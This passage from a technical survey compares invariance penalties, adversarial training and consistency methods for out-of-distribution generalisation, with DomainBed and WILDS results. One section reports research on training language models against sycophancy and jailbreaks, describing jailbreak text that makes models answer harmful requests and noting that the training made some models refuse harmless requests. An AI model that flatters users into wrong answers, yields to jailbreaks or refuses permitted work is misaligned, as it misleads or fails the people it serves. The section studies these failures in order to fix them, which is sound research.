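| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Pareto-based gradient surgery (best baseline) | 73.2% |
| Full method with randomly grouped problems | 73.6% |
| Four versions per problem, no mask | 75.1% |
| Full method with a yes-or-no mask | 77.3% |
| Full method | 79.4% |

The full method scores 14.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but only 4.3 points higher than the same method without the mask. The 4.3 points are the fairest estimate of the mask's contribution. Training without the mask also averages the gradients over the same rewritten problems, yet it scores ten points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain why.

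The effect of the mask also depends on the scale of the gradients. If the four gradients at a weight have a standard deviation of 0.01, M_k is 0.99995 and the mask has almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues' theory assumes that logical content and shortcuts affect separate parameters, which they concede is unlikely in large language models. The paper contains no test by an outside group.

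## Equal outputs under perturbation: adversarial training and invariance penalties compared

The penalties on risks, features and gradients compare averages or distributions across domains. A learner that has two versions of the same input can compare the model's outputs on them directly. Write x̃ for an altered version of x that should keep the same label, and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs. Training with a consistency penalty minimises

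average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · average of D(f(x), f(x̃)).

The altered copies act as a second domain. If f(x) = f(x̃) for every pair, outputs and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains. The risks are then equal, as V-REx requires, and the outputs have the same distribution within each class. A classifier that takes these outputs as input and is optimal in one domain is also optimal in the other, as IRM requires.

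Equal risks do not imply equal outputs. Suppose a model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images, and 0.6 and 0.2 on their altered copies. Its risk is 0.4 in both domains, so the V-REx penalty is zero, although the output has changed on both images. Of the earlier methods, the conditional variance penalty of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen is the most similar. With two versions of each input, the variance within a pair is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs.

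### TRADES

Adversarial training already contains a penalty of this kind. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, split its objective for each example into

clean loss + max over permitted x′: [ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)].

The second term is the largest increase in loss that an alteration can cause, and its weight is fixed at 1. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the weight adjustable and removed the label from the penalty. Their method, TRADES, solves

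minimise over f: average of [ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: ℓ(f(x), f(x′))].

The second loss uses the clean output in place of the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities for the clean and altered inputs.

The robust error is the share of examples that the model misclassifies under some permitted alteration. The objective comes from splitting this error into the ordinary error, measured without any alteration, and the share of examples classified correctly but within ε of the decision boundary. The clean loss controls the ordinary error, and the penalty pushes the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust error from these two terms, and show that no bound of this form can be tighter for all distributions.

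"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict between the accuracy and invariance terms in TRADES with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but changing an input by at most ε can change any of its predictions, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES approaches the striped classifier when λ, the weight on the invariance term, is small, and the constant classifier when λ is large.

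This conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raising λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The table compares methods on a larger network. The attack may change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
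|---|---|---|
| Consistency under random noise | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

The first row shows how much the choice of altered copy matters. In a linear model with d inputs, a random change of a given length moves the output by about 1/√d as much as the worst change of that length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is about 1/55. A model can be very consistent under random noise and still fail under attack. On MNIST, adversarial training already reached 96.0% accuracy under attack, and TRADES reached 96.1%.

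### Virtual adversarial training

Because the TRADES penalty does not use labels, it can also be applied to unlabelled inputs. Virtual adversarial training had used this property four years earlier. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* and gave a fuller account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). For each input, the method looks for the small change r that most alters the predicted probabilities:

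max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε: D(p(x), p(x + r)).

The change is "virtually" adversarial because it targets the model's own prediction instead of the true label.

The divergence D is zero at r = 0 and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and gradient ascent cannot start from that point. TRADES avoids this by starting from a slightly noisy copy of the input. Virtual adversarial training uses curvature instead. For small r, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. As *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains, the worst direction is then H's dominant eigenvector, which a few rounds of power iteration can approximate. According to Miyato and colleagues, computing the gradient of the penalty takes at most two extra pairs of forward and backward passes.

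For example, suppose a logistic classifier has weights (3, 4) and ε is 0.1 in the Euclidean norm. The worst change is (0.06, 0.08), which moves the score by 0.5. The penalty is about 0.031 at an input where the predicted probability is 50%, but only about 0.001 where it is 99%. The method therefore acts mainly near the decision boundary and moves it away from the data, labelled and unlabelled. With an added term that favours confident predictions, the method achieved the best semi-supervised results of its time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

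### Logit pairing

Logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares logits instead of probabilities. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, adversarial logit pairing finds an x′ that raises the loss on the true label, then minimises a weighted average of the clean and attacked losses plus

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

Stronger tests showed that adversarial logit pairing was less robust than first claimed. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way under the conditions specified in the original work, and it classified at most 0.6% of the attacked images correctly.

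Two versions that needed less computation did not use attacks in training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of unaltered images, often from different classes, while logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. Neither compares an input with an altered copy, so there was little reason to expect robustness, yet both seemed to provide it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found that both methods only made it harder for gradient-based attacks to find harmful alterations, which is the gradient masking described earlier. Adversarial logit pairing could give some real robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

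Like the CORAL penalty, these penalties depend on scale. Shrinking all the logits lowers the penalty without changing any predicted label, so any perturbation that fooled the network before still does. The clean loss discourages this but does not rule it out.

### The two families compared

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) writes IRM and adversarial training in the same notation, with a linear classifier on top of learned features. The table compares the broader families that the two methods belong to.

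| | Adversarial training and adversarial consistency penalties | Invariance penalties across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the variation | A search for the most harmful alteration of each input | Whoever collects the data and defines the domains |
| Is it bounded? | Yes, by a radius around each input | Not in advance |
| Is the label assumed unchanged? | Yes, for every altered input | No, the label for a given input may change |
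| Are there pairs? | Yes, each input and its altered copy | Usually not |
| What is guaranteed | Low risk under small shifts, if the search finds the worst alterations | Low risk in new domains, if the domains are varied enough and the causal assumptions hold |

When each training example is paired with its worst permitted alteration, the altered copy never has a lower loss than the original. The two average losses can then be equal only if no permitted alteration raises the loss on any example, so applying V-REx to the clean and worst-case copies is as strict as requiring equal losses example by example. When V-REx compares two hospitals, neither one's losses are bound to be higher, so high losses in one group of patients can offset low losses in another.

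The conditions imposed by adversarial training and invariance penalties do not imply each other. A predictor can be stable under small changes and still use a large spurious feature, as the colour classifier on Colored MNIST did at every radius below 0.5. Conversely, the striped classifier of Zhang and colleagues is correct for every input, so it is optimal in any domain with the same labelling rule and meets the IRM condition exactly, but its robust error is 100%.

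### Adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, go further and argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. They analyse linear regression with Gaussian data, where the label depends only on core features and the spurious features are correlated with these. If a rule with weights a has mean squared error σ², its average loss under the worst alteration of size ε is

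σ² + 2√(2/π) · εσ‖a‖_* + ε²‖a‖_*².

ERM minimises only the first term. The other terms penalise large weights, and spreading the weights over more features can often make them smaller.

Suppose the target Y always equals the core feature X1, and a second input X2 equals X1 in training. The rules "predict X1" and "predict the average of X1 and X2" then both have zero training error. An adversary with a Euclidean limit of ε can move the first prediction by ε but the second by only 0.71ε, because it has to split the perturbation between the two inputs. Adversarial training therefore selects the average. In a new domain where X2 = −X1, the average is always 0.

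Under the maximum norm, the adversary can change both inputs by ε at once, so using X2 brings no advantage. The advantage returns if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If X2 = 3·X1, for example, the rule X2/3 moves by only ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues find the same pattern in calculations with two core features and three spurious ones. Their theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which is not true of pixels.

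They then tested 20 image networks trained adversarially on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks covered two architectures, two norms and five attack sizes. One test placed objects on backgrounds from their own class or from random classes. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of one network trained with the Euclidean norm by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. Nine of the ten networks trained with the Euclidean norm lost more percentage points of accuracy than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained with the maximum norm.

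When only the last layer was retrained on Waterbirds, all ten networks adversarially trained with the Euclidean norm, and six of the ten trained with the maximum norm, had a larger accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary network did. Adversarially trained networks also lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. These comparisons support the theory, although ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background.

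In a last experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green according to their class, in both the training and test data. The more reliable the tint was, the better ordinary networks withstood adversarial attacks. A spurious feature can therefore increase adversarial robustness as long as it remains reliable.

### When adversarial training helps under natural shifts

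Yi and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for small shifts. Let κ be the average, over the training inputs, of the largest change in loss within a distance of 2r. They prove that for any distribution within W_∞ distance r of the training distribution, the risk is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

average training loss + κ + M · √(((2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / n),

where M bounds the loss, d is the number of inputs and D is the largest distance between two inputs, as a sum of absolute differences. A model whose loss changes little near the training data has a small κ, however it was trained.

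The last term makes the bound uninformative for images. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, D can be as large as 3,072. At r = 0.031, this makes the exponent about six million, so no real dataset is large enough. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the result also does not cover distant domains, such as cartoons for a model trained on photographs.

In their experiments, adversarial training improved performance on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, and on shifted text data. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet also helped after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Moayeri and colleagues found no benefit on corrupted ImageNet images. Accuracy on those images was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary accuracy in all their networks, so adversarial training lowered both. The attack size used in training may explain the difference between the two studies' results, because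 larger attacks reduce ordinary accuracy more. Neither study gives a reason to expect adversarial training to help when a spurious correlation breaks.

### Adversarial examples as new domains

A small change in pixels cannot turn a summer street into a winter one. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measure the size of an alteration by how far it moves the features in the network's last hidden layer. They have only one training domain and create others from it:

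1. Train the network on the current data.
2. Change each sampled image by gradient ascent to raise its loss minus γ times half the squared distance its features move. The label stays fixed.
3. Add the altered images to the data and repeat, starting from the images of the previous round.

This is the priced objective of Sinha and colleagues with a different distance. The altered images stay in the dataset, whereas adversarial training discards them after each step. For large γ, the objective is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to

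(1/γ) · ‖θ_y − Σ p_j θ_j‖²,

where θ_j contains the final-layer weights for class j, and p_j is its predicted probability. With two classes and a probability of 90% on the right one, the difference is 0.1·(θ_y − θ_other). A norm penalty pulls all weights towards zero, whereas this penalty pulls the probability-weighted average of the class weights towards those of the correct class.

Volpi and colleagues train several networks, each with a different value of γ, and use whichever is most confident on each test image. They report better performance than standard training on new digit datasets and on labelling street scenes in new seasons and weather.

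The choice of distance is also a weakness. If the network's features mainly encode a spurious attribute, changing that attribute moves them a long way and incurs a large penalty for the adversary. On Colored MNIST, an ERM network relies on colour, so the adversary could incur a smaller penalty by changing a digit's shape than by changing its colour, even though the network should learn to withstand changes in colour, not shape.

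### V-REx with attacks as domains

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, apply V-REx, a domain-generalisation penalty, to adversarial training. A network trained against one type of attack often fails against another, so they treat each type as a domain and unaltered images as another. The domains change throughout training because the attacks adapt to the network. Ibrahim and colleagues add the penalty only once accuracy on the training attacks has peaked or stopped rising. To check that the attacks produce different distributions, they trained a classifier to identify which of nine attacks had altered an image. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

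The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the column for all attacks together, an image counts as correct only if every attack fails on it. The last two columns give accuracy under attacks that were not used to train any of the networks.

| Training | No attack | All attacks together | Recolouring | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack type | 80.8% | 16.9% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
| Average over attack types | 80.0% | 14.2% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
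| Average over attack types, with V-REx | 76.8% | 23.5% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| One attack combining three norms | 78.6% | 16.5% | 56.0% | 17.6% |
| Combined attack, with V-REx | 77.4% | 19.6% | 58.2% | 22.7% |

Averaging over attack types did worse than training against one type, and V-REx did better than both. On MNIST, V-REx raised accuracy against all attacks together from 3.4% to 25.9%. The gain came from new attacks and stronger settings, since accuracy against the training attacks together hardly changed (63.2% and 63.4%). Both combined scores leave out one attack so strong that every network scored below 6% against it. Ibrahim and colleagues give no guarantee for attacks they did not test.

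V-REx has an advantage here that it lacked in the linear example, because all the domains contain the same images with the same labels, so label noise cannot make their risks differ. But some attacks are harder to resist than others, and the penalty can equalise risks by worsening performance on the easier domains. On MNIST, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.0% to 90.0%. On CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions, V-REx raised the averaging method's mean score from 26.5% to 48.2%, but training against a single attack type gave 52.3%.

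### Consistency training of language models

Language models also change their answers for irrelevant reasons. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request to make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model often behaves well without the added text, so its response to the clean prompt can be the target for the altered prompt.

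*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to treat a clean prompt and an altered version of it alike. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced by Chua and colleagues, holds the output equal. The original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give that answer to the altered prompt. If the answer is a random sample from the original model, the average training loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's response distribution on the clean prompt and the new model's on the altered prompt, plus a constant. BCT is therefore a consistency penalty with a fixed reference, so the model cannot satisfy it by changing its answers to clean prompts to match its bad answers to altered ones.

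Activation consistency training (ACT) holds the model's internal activations equal. It minimises the average over layers and token positions of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the original model. It uses only the positions at the end of the prompt where the two texts match, because training on all positions was unstable.

For sycophancy, the models were trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its ordinary MMLU accuracy rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, improved from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT. Fine-tuning it on answers from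 the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo reduced MMLU accuracy to 66.4%, which shows the value of training on the model's own answers.

The jailbreak experiments used requests that the model refused on their own but answered when the extra text was added. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so a good model should answer them.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
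|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The two sets of harmless requests have only 86 and 105 items, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. The scores also record only whether the model refused, not how good its answers were.

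The extra refusals probably come from the training data. Every pair had a refusal as its target, so jailbreak-like wording predicted refusal perfectly and could serve as a spurious feature. Pairs made from harmless requests would penalise this shortcut. Irpan and colleagues left out data against over-refusal to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding it would reduce the problem.

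Equal outputs and equal activations were different conditions in practice. In Gemma 3 4B, training for equal outputs (BCT) increased the distance between the activations for clean and altered prompts, while training for equal activations (ACT) hardly changed the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, possibly because the BCT gradients dominated.

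Both methods also depend on the clean response being right. If a model already answers a harmful request when no text has been added to it, training would teach the model to answer it consistently, so Irpan and colleagues filtered such cases out. People also have to choose which changes to a prompt are irrelevant, just as users of adversarial training choose how far an input can move before its label might change.

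## Whether the penalties beat pooled training in controlled comparisons

Researchers who propose a penalty usually test it with their own choice of network, settings and baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) introduces DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions.

The first version of DomainBed, from 2020, has seven image datasets: the synthetic Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, wildlife-camera images from Beery and colleagues, and two collections of objects in several styles, Office-Home and DomainNet. The nine methods include ERM, group DRO, IRM, CORAL, an MMD penalty, and domain-adversarial networks with and without matching within classes. DomainBed holds out each domain in turn and trains on the rest. Every method, including ERM, gets 20 random combinations of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated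 the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Much of the apparent progress disappeared under equal conditions. The best published accuracy Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for PACS was 84.5%, and risk extrapolation had reached 71.1%. In DomainBed, ERM scored 85.7% and risk extrapolation (V-REx) scored 85.8%. Risk extrapolation therefore gained almost 15 points from the training setup but beat ERM by only 0.1 points in that setup. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

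### Choosing the penalty weight

A penalty needs a weight λ, but in domain generalisation no test data are available for choosing it. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing λ and the other hyperparameters.

- Training-domain validation keeps back a fifth of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those examples. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
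- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It assumes that all domains are random draws from one population.
- Oracle selection picks the settings with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid benchmark, because it uses data that the learner should not have. They limit it to 20 queries per method and do not allow early stopping.

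Choosing λ by validation on the training domains biases the choice towards zero. With unlimited data, λ = 0 gives the lowest average risk on those domains, because ERM minimises that risk. Validation can select a positive λ only if the penalty reduces overfitting, or by chance. In the linear example, it would always select pooled least squares over "predict X1", which has sixteen times the average training risk.

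Leave-one-domain-out validation fails for a different reason when there are only two training domains. Each trial then trains on a single domain, so the variance of the risks is zero and V-REx is the same as ERM. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero at that domain's optimum. In both running examples, every λ would therefore get the same score, apart from the effects of finite data and imperfect training.

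Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and it needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

### The DomainBed results

The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains, with models selected by training-domain validation. The first release of DomainBed did not include V-REx. The V-REx developers later ran their method on these four datasets, which needed the least compute, and took the other figures from the published DomainBed results.

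| Test accuracy | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7% | 67.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 66.6% | 78.1% | 51.8% |
| V-REx | 85.8% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 52.1% |

The standard errors are as large as 1.1 points, so the table doesn't support preferring either penalty to ERM. Across all seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL was the best of the penalties at 67.2%, and group DRO came last at 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

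The figures are hard to reproduce exactly. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the released code, run with the supplied random seeds, tries different settings from the ones that produced the published results. If a later paper runs only its own method and copies the baselines, as the V-REx comparison did, its results and the baselines may therefore come from different random searches, and differences of a point or less mean little.

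### Why Colored MNIST scores only 52%

IRM and V-REx originally scored 66.9% and 68.7% on Colored MNIST. The DomainBed figure is an average over three test domains. Only one of these is the original test, and very low accuracy on it lowers the average.

| Colour agrees with label in the test domain | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
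| 90% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% (original test) | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the first two rows, training includes the domain with reversed colours, so colour agrees with the label on only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images. ERM therefore learns shape without any penalty and scores close to the 75% limit.

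In the original test, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the validation images and shape for at most 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects a network that relies on colour, whichever method trained it, and its accuracy is 10% once the colours reverse. With oracle selection, which uses the test domain, IRM reaches 65.2%, close to the first published result, which was also tuned on the test domain. The penalty can do what its developers claimed, but validation on the training domains alone does not identify the λ it needs.

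### Naturally occurring shifts

Colored MNIST is artificial, and the domains in DomainBed's other datasets differ mostly in picture style. The WILDS collection (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) contains shifts that arise in real use. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports comparisons on two WILDS datasets, FMoW and iWildCam. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, and its test images differ from the training images in time and region. iWildCam contains images of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, and its test images come from new camera locations.

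The comparison includes quantile risk minimisation, by Eastwood and colleagues, and risk distribution matching, which compares the distributions of risks across domains. The last two methods in the table also use unlabelled inputs from the test domain, so they do not meet the strict definition of domain generalisation. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results, so rare species count as much as common ones.

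| Method | FMoW, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 29.1% | 34.6% | 6.2% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 46.9% | 28.9% | 40.8% | 10.5% |
| Risk distribution matching | 47.2% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 29.5% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 31.5% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

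None of the three methods that rely on similarity between training domains clearly beats ERM on FMoW, and all three do worse than ERM on iWildCam. Accuracy on iWildCam varies widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.5 points for ERM and 10.1 for IRM. IRM's deficit in macro F1 is clearer, because the standard deviations for that metric are below 1.5 points.

In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis also found no version of IRM that beat ERM on PACS. In 2026, Han and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues each reported that their new penalties added about two points on PACS, but no other group has tested them. DomainBed's 2020 finding therefore still broadly holds for the older penalties.

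### Why pooled training is hard to beat

The difficulty of choosing λ explains the Colored MNIST result but probably not the others. If it were the main obstacle on photographs too, oracle selection should narrow the gap between IRM and ERM. On the other six DomainBed datasets, however, ERM's average lead grows from 1.1 points with training-domain validation to 1.8 points with oracle selection. A search over 20 random settings can miss a good λ, so the comparison does not completely rule out this explanation.

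Another possibility is that the spurious features in these benchmarks do little harm. In every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, changing the domain alters the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. Whatever improves accuracy in the training domains should then improve it in other domains too, as the larger network and stronger augmentation did for ERM. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues as evidence for this relation between the two accuracies.

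On FMoW, too, methods with higher accuracy on the training distribution tend to have higher test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report each method's test accuracy and its drop from accuracy on the training distribution, so adding the two gives the training-distribution accuracy. For the ten methods and variants they tested, this ranges from 55.3% to 59.1% and ranks them in the same order as test accuracy, except that ERM and IRM tie on the test data. The correlation is 0.98, although four of the ten are versions of LADDER. Where accuracies rise together like this, a penalty that lowers accuracy in the training domains will usually lower it in the test domain too. The relation is reversed on Colored MNIST, where the network that does best on the training domains does worst on the test domain.

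Pretraining may also have made it easier to generalise to the test domains. For all datasets except the two based on MNIST, DomainBed starts from a network trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. On PACS, ERM classified 97.8% of photographs correctly after fine-tuning on only paintings, cartoons and sketches. When each of the other three domains was held out instead, accuracy was between 78.0% and 88.1%. Accuracy may have been higher on photographs because the network had seen photographs in pretraining, or because they are easier to classify. DomainBed has no runs without pretraining that would separate the two explanations.

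Some failures look like optimisation problems. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, accuracy was 41.2% for ERM, 35.7% for IRM and 33.7% for group DRO. Oracle selection hardly changed these figures (41.6%, 36.0% and 34.0%). All methods train for the same number of steps, so a penalty that slows learning would produce such a gap. Longer training would test this explanation. IRM's non-convex objective could also leave training at a poor solution.

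### Label noise

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for conditions under which the penalties should help and identified label noise as one. They studied a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples. Some inputs are invariant features, some are spurious, and the rest are random values that the classifier can use only to memorise individual examples. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the data.

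Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, and each label is then flipped with probability η. A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorise the flipped examples, a share η of the data. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the recorded label, a share of

(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη.

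The spurious classifier has to memorise a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more of the training examples than the invariant one. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.9, that is 100 more examples if there is no label noise, but only 50 more if a quarter of the labels are flipped. Memorising an example makes the weights larger, so noise reduces the invariant classifier's advantage. If the spurious rule is simpler to begin with, ERM can then end up selecting it.

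Qiao and Low show that IRM, V-REx and group DRO resist label noise during training in a way that ERM does not. For V-REx, one reason may be that if the network starts to memorise one domain faster than the others, that domain's risk falls below the mean and its weight in the gradient shrinks or becomes negative.

This resistance improved generalisation in their synthetic experiments. On real datasets with added label noise, they found no clear evidence that the penalties beat ERM. They suggest that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in theory, which agrees with the evidence from FMoW.

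### Whether more domains would help

Three or four training domains may be too few for any penalty to identify the spurious features. In the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more domains than there are spurious features. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) show in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that the number of domains needed depends on which statistics a method uses.

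In that model, the inputs with label 1 in domain e have the mean

Aμ_c + Bμ_e,

where μ_c and μ_e are the means of the invariant and spurious features, and the matrices A and B mix them into the inputs. The first part is the same in every domain, so any difference between two domains' means comes from spurious features. The method ISR-Mean finds the directions in which the means do not differ, keeps only those, and fits an ordinary classifier to them. It needs as many domains as IRM. In the earlier example with two training domains and two spurious features, it would keep the sum of the two, as IRM does.

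A second method, ISR-Cov, uses covariances. Given the label, the inputs in domain e have covariance

σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ.

Subtracting one domain's covariance from another's leaves a multiple of BBᵀ, which contains every spurious direction. Two domains are therefore enough for any number of spurious features, as long as σ_e differs between them. If both domains have the same spurious variance, the difference is zero and gives the method no information.

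Both methods need only an eigenvector calculation and a convex fit, so they avoid IRM's optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues report better results than IRM on synthetic tasks. When they applied ISR-Mean to the features of trained networks, it consistently raised worst-group accuracy on the image and text datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used.

A shortage of domains probably doesn't fully explain IRM's results on real data. Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 camera locations in iWildCam, far more domains than DomainBed offers, and IRM still did worse than ERM. Even 64 domains could be too few, though, if the photographs have more than 64 spurious features.

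### How many examples each domain needs

Ahuja and colleagues had calculated sample sizes for IRM. Zheng asks how the number of examples needed per domain depends on the number of domains. With E training domains and N examples in each, the main bound on the excess training loss of ERM has the form

√(χ/(EN)) + Q/N,

where χ depends on the range of the loss and the required confidence. Q depends mainly on how flexible the class of predictors is; it also grows slowly with N, which the following calculation ignores. To bring the bound down to ε, Zheng proposes the criterion

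N ≥ χ/(2ε²E) + Q/ε.

Adding domains reduces the number of examples needed in each, but never below Q/ε. The criterion underestimates the number needed, by up to a factor of two, because its derivation drops a positive term. If χ/E = 1, Q = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives 60 examples per domain, but the bound is then still 0.146, and reaching 0.1 takes about 120.

Zheng's guarantee for new domains includes a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which adding domains or examples does not by itself reduce. For the original Colored MNIST test, with a loss between 0 and 1, this term is at least 1.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the error in this case, where a guarantee is most needed.

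Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, start from an earlier bound by Gouk and colleagues. It limits the gap between average training loss and expected risk in a new domain, when all domains are random draws from one population. As they print it, for m domains with n examples each, the bound consists of terms for the flexibility of the predictors plus

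5√(log(3/δ)/(2mn)).

The bound cannot hold in general. A counterexample is a single fixed predictor that is always right in half of all domains and always wrong in the other half. The flexibility terms are zero, and with four training domains, 10,000 examples in each and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.036. But in 5 out of 16 draws, the predictor is wrong in at most one of the four training domains, and its average training loss is then at least 0.25 below the true average of 0.5. More examples from the same four domains do not reduce this gap, so the bound needs a term that depends only on the number of domains.

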